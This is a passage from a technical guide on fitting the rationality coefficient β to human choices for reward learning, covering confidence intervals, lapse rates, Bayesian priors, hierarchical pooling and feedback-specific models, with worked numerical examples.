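A comparison with reward gap Δ contributes Δ²p(1 − p) to the information, where p is the model's probability of a correct answer. At β = 0.664, p is 0.66 for the small gaps and 0.88 for the large ones:

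- ten comparisons with gap 1: 10 × 1 × 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2
- ten comparisons with gap 3: 10 × 9 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 9.5

The total is about 11.75, so the standard error is 1/√11.75 ≈ 0.29. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 0.09 to 1.24.

That interval is based on approximating the log-likelihood as a symmetric parabola, but here the curve is steeper below the peak than above it. A likelihood-ratio interval uses the actual curve and includes every β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, where 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the twenty answers, it runs from about 0.17 to 1.37. Both ends are higher than in the symmetric interval, which makes random choice (β = 0) less plausible.

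The two intervals agree better as choices accumulate. Reverdy and Leonard simulated a decision-maker with a β of 4 choosing among ten options, and repeated the simulation 100 times for each number of choices. Beyond about 100 choices, the spread of the estimates closely matched the curvature formula's prediction. With fewer than 50, the estimates were too high on average, which matters when deciding how many questions to ask. With twenty answers, the likelihood-ratio interval is the better one to report, and it requires only two more bisections, one for each end.

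Both intervals are wide. With a coefficient of 0.17, the participant would pick the better of two paths one point apart 54% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 80% of the time at 1.37.

Both intervals also assume that the answers are independent and come from one person with a single β. If an analyst pools answers from many people and ignores the differences between them, the standard error will usually be too small. Resampling whole participants instead of single answers gives a more accurate standard error.

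### Perfect scores, chance scores and ties

Suppose the participant had answered all twenty questions correctly and earned the full 40 points. The model's expected total stays below 40 at every finite β, so the log-likelihood keeps rising as β increases and the estimate is infinite. But a person who sometimes errs can still get a perfect score, and someone with a true β of 2 would do so on these questions 27% of the time.

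Software will usually return a large finite number instead, which depends on where the search stopped. A lower bound is more useful. A person with a β of 1.17 would answer all twenty correctly only 5% of the time, so the analyst can report with 95% confidence that β is at least about 1.2. Harder questions would narrow down β further, and a Bayesian prior would also keep the estimate finite.

Capping the search at a maximum β is a common remedy, but it has the serious drawback that estimates can pile up at the cap. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Nunes and Rudiuk, 2018) demonstrated this by fitting β and a learning rate to simulated players who chose among slot machines whose payouts they had to learn. The true values of β lay between about 1.3 and 11.6, and the search had the same limits. Many estimates fell exactly at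 the limits, some even after 200 trials. A smooth penalty on extreme values largely avoided this.

Nunes and Rudiuk had a harder problem than calibration with stated rewards, because the players' estimates of the payouts were also unknown. When β is the only parameter and the log-likelihood is concave, the estimate equals the cap whenever the uncapped maximum lies at or beyond it. Participants whose estimates equal the cap all appear equally rational, so they can't be ranked against each other. Nunes and Rudiuk also remark that raising β above about 10 makes little visible difference to choices, but that figure applies only to their reward scale, in which payout probabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

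Random choice earns 20 points on average in the example, so a participant who earned exactly 20 would have an estimated β of zero, and one who earned 19 would have an estimate of about −0.04. A negative β means the person tends to choose the worse option. Jeon and colleagues describe the extreme case, always picking the worst option, as anti-rational.

A slightly negative estimate is usually noise. The standard error at β = 0 is 1/√25 = 0.2 for these questions, so estimates for people who click at random will often fall below zero. A strongly negative estimate more often comes from a mistake in the study, such as swapped answer buttons, a reward with the wrong sign, or participants who judge the paths by a different rule from the analyst's.

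Ghosal and colleagues restrict the search to positive values. This is sensible for a system that will later learn from the person, because a negative coefficient would make it treat every choice as evidence against the chosen option. In a calibration study, however, the restriction hides the mistakes just described and biases group averages upward. If every negative estimate becomes zero, a group of people answering these twenty questions at random will have an average estimated β of about 0.08 instead of 0. It is better to fit without the restriction, investigate any negative estimates, and apply any limit afterwards.

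When all the options in a question have the same reward, the model gives them equal probability at every β. The question then adds a constant to the log-likelihood, which doesn't change its slope or curvature. If every question is like this, the log-likelihood is flat and β can't be estimated. Software may still return its starting value, so it is worth checking whether the standard error is missing or enormous.

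### Allowing for careless answers

Under the Boltzmann formula, errors become extremely rare as the reward gap grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention, on easy questions as well as hard ones.

Suppose the participant answers one more comparison, with a gap of 10 points, and gets it wrong. At β = 0.664 the model gives such an error a probability of about 1 in 770. The matching equation becomes

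33 = 10σ(β) + 30σ(3β) + 10σ(10β),

and the estimate drops from 0.66 to 0.18. A correct answer to the same question would have raised it by only about 0.001. The new estimate also describes the other answers badly. It predicts 63% correct at a gap of 3, where the participant got 90%.

A lapse rate, λ, allows for such slips. It is a fixed share of answers that the person gives at random, whatever the rewards. With m options, the probability of choosing option c becomes

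(1 − λ) P(c) + λ/m,

where P(c) is the ordinary Boltzmann probability. If λ is 10% and there are two options, half of the random answers happen to be right, so the error rate never falls below 5%. A mistake at a gap of 10 is then roughly a 1-in-20 event, and it has little influence on β.

| Answers | β with no lapses | β with a 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original twenty | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| The same twenty and one error at gap 10 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

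When the model includes lapses, the extra error lowers the estimate by only about 0.01. The original twenty answers also give a higher β than before, because the lapse rate now accounts for some of their errors. A coefficient fitted with lapses should therefore be used with its lapse rate. An analyst who fits β = 0.78 with λ = 10% and then puts 0.78 into the plain Boltzmann formula will overestimate how reliable the person is.

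Choosing the lapse rate λ is harder than adding it to the model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, fitted λ to their data. They note that an influential earlier study (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) fixed it at 10% without explaining why. Twenty answers like those in the example cannot determine λ, because the best log-likelihood is −10.08 with no lapses and −10.12 with a 10% lapse rate, a negligible difference.

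Very easy questions help estimate the lapse rate. At a reward gap of 10, the participant should almost never err through ordinary noise, so nearly all the errors there must come from lapses or misunderstandings. If a participant gets 2 of 40 such questions wrong, the error rate is 5%, which suggests a lapse rate of about 10%, since a random guess between two options is right half the time. The harder questions then determine β. Fitting β and the lapse rate together uses all the answers, but the log-likelihood with lapses is not guaranteed to be concave, so the analyst should start the search from several points or use a grid.

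A lapse rate also lets the analyst keep participants who make a single glaring mistake, without that mistake dominating their estimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead excluded participants who preferred a path that ended at a sheep. But the lapse rate will also absorb errors with other causes, such as a misread rule, and misattribute them to inattention, so the analyst still needs to tabulate errors by question type before fitting.

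## Fitting the coefficient by Bayesian inference

A maximum-likelihood fit uses only the participant's own answers, so a short session leaves β uncertain and a perfect score makes the estimate infinite. Bayesian inference adds a prior, a probability distribution over the values the analyst thinks β might take before seeing the answers. The posterior distribution is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled to add up to one.

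### Computing the posterior on a grid

This example uses the same twenty answers as before, with six right out of ten at a gap of 1 point and nine right out of ten at a gap of 3. The analyst's prior on β is lognormal (log β is normally distributed), with a median of 1 per point and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The prior is wide, with 95% of its probability between 0.14 and 7.1.

The calculation has four steps:

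1. List evenly spaced values of β.
2. At each value, compute the prior density and the likelihood of the twenty answers.
3. Multiply the two.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products.

| β | Prior density | Likelihood (peak = 1) | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.610 | 0.273 | 0.167 | 11.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.627 | 0.840 | 0.527 | 34.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.510 | 0.960 | 0.490 | 32.3% |
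| 1.00 | 0.399 | 0.584 | 0.233 | 15.4% |
| 1.25 | 0.311 | 0.241 | 0.075 | 5.0% |
| 1.50 | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.019 | 1.3% |
| 1.75 | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| 2.00 | 0.157 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Weighting each β by its posterior probability gives a mean of 0.68. A much finer grid gives the same mean to two decimals, but the analyst needs the finer grid for the median and the interval.

Grids take a lot of computation when a model has many parameters. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses this point-by-point multiplication to model how people work out each other's motives from choices in simple money games. A grid with nine values for each of seven parameters has about 4.8 million points, so the paper uses a weighted random sample of points for its larger models. A thousand-point grid for β alone takes a fraction of a second to compute.

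Now suppose a second analyst expects more careful participants, and uses a lognormal prior with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Fine grids give these results:

| Prior | Middle 95% of the prior | Posterior mean | Posterior median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, median 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.23 to 1.31 |
| Confident, median 2 | 0.75 to 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.53 to 1.63 |

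The wide prior gives nearly the same estimate as maximum likelihood (0.66), while the confident prior raises the median by almost half. When the options differ by 1 point, the two medians imply 66% and 73% correct answers. In terms of precision on the log scale, the confident prior is equivalent to about fifteen more answers like these, and the wide prior to about four. That much influence is reasonable if the confident prior summarises earlier participants in the same task, but not if it's a guess. When the choice of prior matters this much, the analyst should report both results.

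Some software returns only the peak of the posterior. This maximum a posteriori estimate maximises the sum of the log prior and the log-likelihood, as Reverdy and Leonard describe. It is quick to compute, but it depends on the scale used for β. Under the wide prior, the density over β peaks at 0.60, while the density over log β peaks at β = 0.71. The median is 0.66 on both scales, so it is the safer single number to report.

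### When the participant makes no mistakes

If the participant gets all twenty questions right, the likelihood rises towards 1 as β grows. With a flat prior, which treats all positive values of β as equally plausible, the posterior is proportional to this likelihood. Because the curve stays near 1 for all large β, the area under it is infinite, and no rescaling can make that area equal one. Such a posterior is called improper, and it has no median or credible interval.

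A single wrong answer at any nonzero gap solves the problem, because the likelihood then falls exponentially at high β. *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors* (Speckman, Lee and Sun, 2009) studies the conditions for a finite estimate and a proper posterior in a wide class of choice models.

Cutting the flat prior off at a maximum makes the posterior proper, but the maximum then largely determines the estimate. The posterior median for the perfect scorer is 6.4 with a maximum of 10 and 51 with a maximum of 100.

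The lognormal priors give more sensible estimates. Under the wide prior, the median is 3.5 and the 95% interval is 1.2 to 13. Under the confident prior, the median is 2.9 and the interval is 1.4 to 6.6. The lower ends are close because the answers rule out low values of β. The upper ends differ by a factor of two because a very careful person and an even more careful one would both be likely to get a perfect score, so only the prior limits β from above.

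Even a proper prior can fail here if it gives too much probability to very large values. In 2008, Gelman and colleagues recommended the Cauchy distribution as a default prior for logistic regression, which is the statistical model for a set of comparisons. The Cauchy density falls only as 1/β², and a perfect scorer's likelihood does not make the posterior fall any faster, so the posterior has a median but no finite mean. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) proves that this happens whenever a single variable separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Software that samples from the posterior will still print an average, but that average will not converge as the number of samples grows. Ghosh and colleagues recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal. The lognormal's tail is also light enough to give a finite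 mean, which is 4.4 for the perfect scorer under the wide prior.

### The Jeffreys penalty

Analysts who don't want to choose a prior can use the Jeffreys prior, which is determined by the design of the task. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it gives little weight to values of β at which people's choices would provide almost no information about β. Adding half the logarithm of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood and maximising the sum gives an estimate often named after David Firth, who proposed it in 1993 to reduce bias.

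When every comparison has the same gap, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one. If a participant gets 20 of 20 right at a gap of 2, the adjusted count is 20.5 right and 0.5 wrong, or odds of 41 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of 41, which is 3.71, by the gap gives a β of 1.86 instead of infinity. For someone with 18 right, the estimate drops only from 1.10 to 1.00. In the example with mixed gaps, the penalty lowers the estimate from 0.66 to 0.59, and a perfect score gives about 3.0.

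Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the penalised estimate is always finite, as long as the data contain some information about each parameter, and that the penalty moves the fitted probabilities towards 50%. Their example is the Philadelphia 76ers, a basketball team that had lost all 17 of its games. Standard software estimated the team's strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. A test using those numbers would give no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. The same error can occur without warning in a calibration study when a participant gets every choice right.

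A symmetric interval around the penalised estimate can miss large coefficients. For a participant who chooses the better option on 20 of 20 questions with a reward gap of 2, the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 3.29. No other result on those questions gives a higher upper end, so if the true β is 4, the interval will never contain it. Kosmidis and Firth show that every design has this problem for large enough coefficients. After a perfect score, the analyst should therefore treat only the lower end as informative.

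The Jeffreys prior also changes with the questions, even if the participants are the same. That makes it a useful default for a single fit, but a poor description of how β varies among people.

### What "uninformative" means

A flat prior looks neutral, but it is flat only on one scale. Suppose the analyst is sure that β lies between 0.1 and 10 per point, so that the temperature, 1/β, also lies between 0.1 and 10. A prior could be flat on β, on log β or on temperature:

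| Flat on | Prior probability that β is below 1 | Posterior median for the twenty answers |
|---|---|---|
| β | 9% | 0.72 |
| log β | 50% | 0.57 |
| Temperature | 91% | 0.40 |

All three priors could be called uninformative, yet their posterior medians differ by a factor of 1.8. A flat prior on β puts nine-tenths of its probability above 1, which amounts to assuming that most people are careful, while a flat prior on temperature amounts to assuming the opposite.

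The limits set on β also matter. Without a lower limit, the priors flat in log β and in temperature both give improper posteriors, even for the original twenty answers, because both priors put infinite weight near β = 0 and twenty answers can't completely rule out random choice.

Published models use different scales. Stanley and colleagues keep the temperature between 0.02 and 4, so β lies between 0.25 and 50. Ahn, Haines and Zhang (2017), in *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, use a log scale for some positive parameters, but they prefer a bounded scale when the upper limit is below about 20 because it reduces the influence of the prior. In one task, they cap the inverse temperature at 5. They also check that the estimates don't end up near the limit.

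A prior on β also has units. Nunes and Rudiuk used a gamma distribution with a mean of 5 as their smooth penalty, which suited the payouts in their slot-machine task. In the example here, where β is measured per point, the same prior would put the posterior's peak at about 1.0 instead of near 0.66.

A lognormal prior on the coefficient is convenient for calibration. It implies that the temperature, which is the reciprocal of the coefficient, also has a lognormal prior, with the median inverted and the same spread on the log scale. Changing the reward unit changes only the median. Because the prior rules out negative coefficients, a fit that allows them should come first.

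### Pooling people and kinds of feedback

In a study with many participants, the analyst can learn the prior from the data. A hierarchical model does this by treating the participants' coefficients as draws from a group distribution and estimating that distribution along with the coefficients. If participant i gives feedback of kind k, such as comparisons or stops, one version is

log βᵢₖ = μₖ + aᵢ + eᵢₖ.

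Here μₖ is the typical log coefficient for that kind of feedback. The term aᵢ is positive for someone who is more careful than average across all kinds of feedback, and eᵢₖ allows for someone being unusually good or bad at one kind. Both come from normal distributions centred on zero, whose spreads the analyst estimates, so each log β comes from a normal group distribution centred on μₖ. Because aᵢ is shared across kinds of feedback, a participant's fifty comparisons also help estimate the coefficient for their demonstrations.

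A simple way to fit such a model is to start with a rough group distribution and alternate between two steps. The analyst uses the group distribution as the prior for each participant, then updates its centre and spread from the participants' posteriors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A fully Bayesian fit also puts priors on the centres and spreads. A study with 30 people and four kinds of feedback has 120 coefficients, far too many for a grid, so Ahn and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with the program Stan.

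Pooling matters most for participants with few answers. Suppose β has a median of 1 across the group, and log β has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two participants have each answered five comparisons between options whose rewards differ by 2 points. One chose the better option all five times, and the other chose it three times.

| Right answers | β fitted separately | β with pooling (posterior median) |
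|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.25 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Five answers are weak evidence, so both estimates stay close to the group median. The 95% interval for the perfect scorer still runs from 0.5 to 3.0. With a hundred answers each, the estimates would depend mostly on the participants' own data and little on pooling. The group distribution is also the natural prior for a new user who has not done a calibration task.

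### Where pooling helps and where it misleads

Most of the evidence on pooling comes from cognitive modelling, where researchers fit β together with other parameters, such as a learning rate. In *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019) simulated groups of 40 players with known parameters, repeating each simulation 20 times. In a simulation with two kinds of learner, hierarchical fitting recovered every parameter more accurately, on average, than fitting each player separately with a fixed, wide prior. When they varied the number of trials from 50 to 200, this advantage was greatest with few trials.

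Ahn and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier simulation of 30 players in a gambling task, though they illustrate it with a parameter for loss aversion rather than β. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes a case closer to calibration, in which simulations could not precisely recover one person's parameters when choices depended only weakly on expected reward. The real participants' choices also seemed to depend on it only weakly, so the study used a hierarchical model.

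In all these tasks, the players also had to learn what each option was worth. Pooling should help less, for the same number of answers, when the rewards are stated and β is the only parameter to fit.

Pooling can mislead when the participants form distinct groups. Suppose 90 participants have a β of 3 and 10 have a β of 0.3. A single bell curve fitted to their log coefficients has a median β of about 2.4, which matches neither group. If one of the ten careless participants gets three of five choices right at a gap of 2, the pooled model treats the score as bad luck for a member of the large group and estimates a β of about 0.8. That estimate predicts 84% correct at that gap, but the participant's true rate is 65%.

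Piray and colleagues showed this with 10 players who followed one learning rule and 30 who followed another. Ordinary pooling averaged over everyone and overestimated the learning rate in the smaller group. Their method estimates the probability that each player follows each rule and weights the players accordingly, which reduced the error. They also suggest adding a simple model for people who ignore the rewards, so these people don't distort the estimates for everyone else.

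Giving each group its own distribution is simpler when the analyst knows the groups in advance. *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health* (2020) found that fitting patients and healthy controls separately recovered the parameters most accurately. In later work, *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* uses separate priors for people with high and low anxiety, and *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fits a separate group distribution for each type of agent. In a calibration study, trained annotators and members of the public are obvious candidates for separate groups.

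Pooling also invalidates ordinary significance tests on the individual estimates. A t-test assumes that the estimates are independent, but pooling draws them together, so the test finds too many differences. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* was originally going to use such tests. After a reviewer raised the problem, the researchers instead made the difference between conditions a parameter of the model, and their main results still held. A test of whether people are more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations should likewise use the posterior for the difference between the two values of μₖ.

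### Passing the posterior on to reward learning

A system that later learns an unknown reward from the same person needs a value for β. The easy option is to use a single estimate and discard the rest of the posterior. Similarly, Stanley and colleagues' model keeps a full distribution over another person's motives but uses a single fixed temperature for that person's choices.

Using the posterior median in place of the whole posterior does little harm when the reward gaps are small. In the running example, the median of 0.66 predicts 66% correct at a gap of 1 point, and so does an average over the whole posterior. At larger gaps the two predictions diverge. Suppose a system gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that route A is better than route B by 10 points and that B is better by 10. The person is asked twice and chooses A both times. The table shows the odds that A is better, using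 the posterior from the wide prior.

| How the system treats β | After one choice of A | After two choices of A |
|---|---|---|
| Plugs in 0.66 | 735 to 1 | 540,000 to 1 |
| Averages over the posterior separately for each choice | 89 to 1 | 7,900 to 1 |
| Averages over the posterior for both choices together | 89 to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 |

The calibration left some probability on low coefficients such as 0.15. A person with that coefficient would choose the worse of these two routes 18% of the time. Plugging in 0.66 ignores that possibility, so the system's inferences become far too confident.

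Averaging separately for each choice is also wrong, because it treats the person as though they drew a new β for every question. If their β is low, both choices are unreliable. The correct calculation holds β fixed across all of the person's choices and averages only at the end:

P(choices | reward) = Σⱼ P(βⱼ) Πₜ P(cₜ | reward, βⱼ),

where P(βⱼ) is the posterior probability of each grid value and the product runs over the person's later choices cₜ.

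No single cautious value can replace this average, because the system would have to plug in 0.45 after one choice and 0.35 after two to match the correct odds. With a hundred grid points, the full calculation takes about a hundred times as much computation as plugging in one value. The extra computation is trivial for comparisons, but it can be slow for demonstrations, where each likelihood may require planning through a whole task. In that case, a dozen well-spaced values of β, each with its posterior weight, are a reasonable compromise.

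The later choices can also update the system's posterior over β. However, while the reward is unknown, they cannot separate β from the reward's scale without the calibration or a prior on the reward.

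## Separate coefficients for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

A person may choose well between two finished paths but steer badly when producing a path themselves. A single β would then describe neither skill, so it makes sense to fit a separate coefficient for each kind of feedback. The choice formula stays the same, but each kind of feedback has its own choice set and its own mapping from options to trajectories, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding. An option's reward in the formula is the reward of the trajectory it stands for.

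| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could produce, or every move at each step | That trajectory, or that move and its expected consequences |
| Correction | Every change the person could make | The machine's trajectory after the change |
| Stop | Every moment from the start to the end | The machine's trajectory up to that moment |

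The person sees the whole choice set only in a comparison. For demonstrations, corrections and stops, the analyst has to assume which options the person was considering, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make a system learn the wrong reward. In a calibration task the reward is known, so a wrong assumption distorts the estimate of β instead.

If the answers are independent, the log-likelihood of a session is the sum of one term for each kind of feedback. An analyst who does not pool the coefficients can therefore fit each one separately.

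### Comparisons

For a comparison, the likelihood is exactly 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the reward gap between the two options.

The only complication with comparisons is a "no preference" button. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) includes this option in its definition of a comparison, but its simulations leave out pairs whose rewards are nearly equal. Leaving out such pairs is harmless in a calibration, because the experimenter picks the questions from the stated reward before seeing any answers. But dropping the questions on which a participant pressed "no preference" removes the ones they found hardest, which tends to raise the fitted β. Making participants choose every time avoids the problem.

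### Three models of a demonstration

In the whole-trajectory model, which Jeon and colleagues use, a demonstration is a single choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Ghosal and colleagues point out that nobody can pick a trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens, because people see each outcome before they choose their next move. They instead treat a demonstration as a series of choices among moves:

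P(demonstration) = Π exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)).

The product runs over each state s that the person visited and the move a they made there, and the sum runs over every move b available in that state. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of the move plus V, the value of the state it leads to, averaged over the move's random outcomes.

There are two common definitions of V:

- In the optimal-value model, V(s) is the largest Q(s, b). The person judges each move as if they will play perfectly from then on. Jeon and colleagues mention this version as a variant of theirs.
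- In the soft-value model, V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b)). This is the average Q of the moves the person would make in that state, plus a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of the choice. The bonus is larger when more moves are nearly as good as the best one.

In a task without chance or discounting of later rewards, the soft-value and whole-trajectory models are identical. The soft-value probability of a move is exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the V of the next state. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every intermediate V and leaves exp(β × total reward) divided by exp(β V(start)). The denominator equals the sum of exp(β × total reward) over all trajectories, so the result is the whole-trajectory probability. In tasks with chance, the two models give different probabilities.

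### One set of demonstrations, three coefficients

Suppose a participant makes 20 delivery trips in a game with a stated reward. Taking the road always earns 2 points. The ferry sails with probability 3/4, and if it doesn't sail, the trip ends with 0 points. If it sails, the participant picks one of four piers, one worth 4 points and the other three worth 3 points each.

| Outcome | Points | Trips |
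|---|---|---|
| Road | 2 | 4 |
| Ferry cancelled | 0 | 4 |
| Ferry, best pier | 4 | 6 |
| Ferry, one of the other three piers | 3 | 6 |

The participant earned 50 points, or 2.5 per trip. The three models give these estimates:

| Model | Fitted β (per point) |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 0 |
| Soft values | 1.00 |
| Optimal values | 1.25 |

The whole-trajectory model has six options: the road, the cancelled ferry and the four piers. Their average is also 2.5 points, so by the matching condition the estimate is exactly zero. The model treats each cancelled ferry as a decision to earn nothing. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of the ferry's outcome makes the estimate worse, lowering it to −0.26.

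Under optimal values, the ferry is worth 3/4 × 4 = 3 points at the start, one more than the road. The best pier is also worth one point more than the others. The participant took the ferry 16 times out of 20 and the best pier 6 times out of 12, so the equation to solve is

16 + 6 = 20σ(β) + 12 exp(β) / (exp(β) + 3),

which gives β ≈ 1.25.

The soft-value model gives a lower estimate because it assigns the ferry a higher value. At β = 1.00, the choice of piers has a soft value of 4.75 points, so the ferry is worth 3.56 and beats the road by 1.56 points instead of 1. With this larger advantage, a lower β, meaning a less careful participant, can account for the 16 ferry trips.

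No pier is worth 4.75 points. That figure includes a mathematical bonus for having several good options, which the experimenter never awards. Someone who allowed for their own mistakes at the piers would expect about 3.47 points.

β = 0 also means different things in the two step-by-step models. Under optimal values, a person with β = 0 takes the ferry half the time. Under soft values, they take it 74% of the time, because four of the possible routes begin with the ferry.

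We cannot tell from these 20 trips which step-by-step model is right, because both have a log-likelihood of −24.98 at their best β. Most importantly, the calibration should use the same model as the system that later learns from the person's demonstrations. If either model would meet that requirement, the optimal-value model is easier to fit. Its Q values do not depend on β, so the analyst computes them only once and the log-likelihood has a single peak, whereas the soft values have to be recomputed for every β tried.

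### The missing 1/β

Ghosal and colleagues use soft values, but the formula they print is V = E[Q − log π], where π is the probability of a move and the average is over the moves the person would make. This cannot be right in general, because Q is in points and log π is a pure number. The consistent form is

V = E[Q − (1/β) log π].

We can check this by taking the logarithm of the choice probability, which gives log π = βQ − log Σ exp(βQ). Dividing by β and subtracting the result from Q leaves (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). This quantity is the same for every move, so its average over moves is the same too.

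The printed and consistent forms agree at β = 1, so testing the software there would not reveal the difference. At β = 0.1, one of the values Ghosal and colleagues simulated, a choice between two equally good moves should add a 6.9-point bonus, but the printed formula adds only 0.69 points.

Changing the reward scale is a better test. In the ferry example, the printed formula gives 0.95, close to the consistent estimate of 1.00. Multiplying every reward by ten should divide β by ten. The consistent estimate does fall to 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.143. Anyone reusing the formula should put the 1/β back.

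### When there are too many options to list

In a grid with four moves, a 20-step demonstration is one of about 1.1 trillion sequences of moves. With the step-by-step models, the analyst can work backwards instead of listing them all. The analyst starts at the last step, computes Q for each move in each state, uses those values to compute V, and then repeats this for the step before. On a 10-by-10 grid, this takes 8,000 values of Q. In a task without chance, the soft-value version of this calculation also gives the whole-trajectory likelihood.

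A robot arm moves through a continuous space, so its positions cannot all be listed as they can on a grid. Jeon and colleagues cite work that approximates the sum over trajectories by replacing the reward near a good trajectory with a parabola or by sampling.

Sampling is easy to get wrong when fitting β. Suppose a participant with a β of 2 chooses among 100 routes, ten worth 1 point and ninety worth nothing. They pick one of the ten good routes 45% of the time. To save work, the analyst compares each chosen route with one alternative.

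If the analyst draws the alternative at random from the other 99 routes, the fit is correct. When the two routes differ in value, the participant chooses the good one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 2. The only drawback is that the estimate is less precise than with the full choice set.

Now suppose a planning program proposes the alternatives, and half of them are good routes. In pairs with only one good route, that route is now the participant's choice only 45% of the time, and the fitted β is −0.20. The participant has not changed. β is negative because the alternatives are much better than a random draw.

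The correction subtracts the logarithm of each option's sampling probability from β times its reward before applying the choice formula. In the example, the planner is nine times as likely to propose a given good route as a given poor one, so the correction adds log 9, or 2.20, to the estimate and brings it back to 2.

Several systems use sampled alternatives to learn rewards. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare what the person did with deformed trajectories and train the reward function to score the person's version higher. Metz and colleagues (2025) compare demonstrations with random behaviour, which worked better in their experiments than comparing them with other imperfect trajectories. They aimed to learn a reward from simulated experts, and they assumed an infinite β in their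 baseline experiments. Random alternatives are less useful for measuring β, because most are so much worse than any serious attempt that even a careless person will beat them.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) takes a different shortcut, computing the denominator of the likelihood from the best result the person could have achieved. That can work for comparing possible rewards at a fixed β, but not for fitting β. With only the best option in the denominator, the log-likelihood is −β times the person's total shortfall, so it is highest at β = 0 for anyone who ever falls short, however careful they are.

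### Corrections

Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup along a path, and a person pushes it upwards at one point. Jeon and colleagues define the choice set as every push the person could have made. Each push stands for the whole trajectory that results when the change spreads smoothly to the rest of the path. In the simplest version, the start and end stay fixed and the change fades evenly towards both. If a path has five points and the person raises the middle one by 2 cm, the points rise by 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 cm. The likelihood is the usual formula, with the reward of each reshaped trajectory in the exponent.

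Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller choice set. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, they treat a correction as a comparison between the corrected trajectory and the original.

The two choice sets can give very different coefficients. Suppose a participant can raise a robot's path by zero to four notches, giving paths worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2 points. In 20 corrections, they pick the 3-point path ten times, a 2-point path eight times and the 1-point path twice. With all five settings in the choice set, β is 1.00. With only the corrected and original paths, the participant picks the better path all 20 times, so β is infinite. Improving on a bad path is easy, and the two-option version counts the ten corrections that missed the best path as correct choices. Metz and colleagues' 2025 simulations keep only corrections that improve on the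 original, which would guarantee a perfect score in the two-option version.

Pushing a robot also takes effort. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) model the person's reward as the task reward minus a constant λ times the squared force they apply. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* also penalizes effort, and it scores the path after each correction in a series as well as the final path.

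An experimenter can specify the points for the task but not how tiring a push is. Suppose a participant with a β of 2 uses the same five settings, and the effort feels like losing 0.15 points times the square of the number of notches. They will sometimes choose a smaller push that earns less. An analyst who ignores effort will then fit a β of about 0.98 instead of 2.

The analyst can estimate the effort penalty λ along with β. The logarithm of each option's weight is then β times its points minus βλ times its squared effort. This is linear in the two unknown coefficients, β and βλ, so the log-likelihood still has no separate peaks. The design must include some small pushes that earn many points and some large pushes that earn few, because otherwise the data cannot separate the two coefficients. A slider on a screen would remove most of the effort, but the resulting β might not apply to people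 who push a real arm.

A push can also change more than the person intended. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) give the example of dragging a robot arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If the stated reward deducts points for path length, the longer path will lower β even though the person got the distance to the laptop right. The paper proposes letting people move the objects while the robot's motion stays the same, so the choice set is the possible positions of the objects. Ngui, McBeth and Amato generated the test data themselves and leave a study of how people use the method to future work.

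Some papers on corrections use β differently. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses it to measure how well the robot's model explains the person's input, and estimates it together with an unknown reward. A person acting very carefully can still get a low β if something matters to them that the robot cannot represent, such as how close a cup is to the table.

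### When people step in

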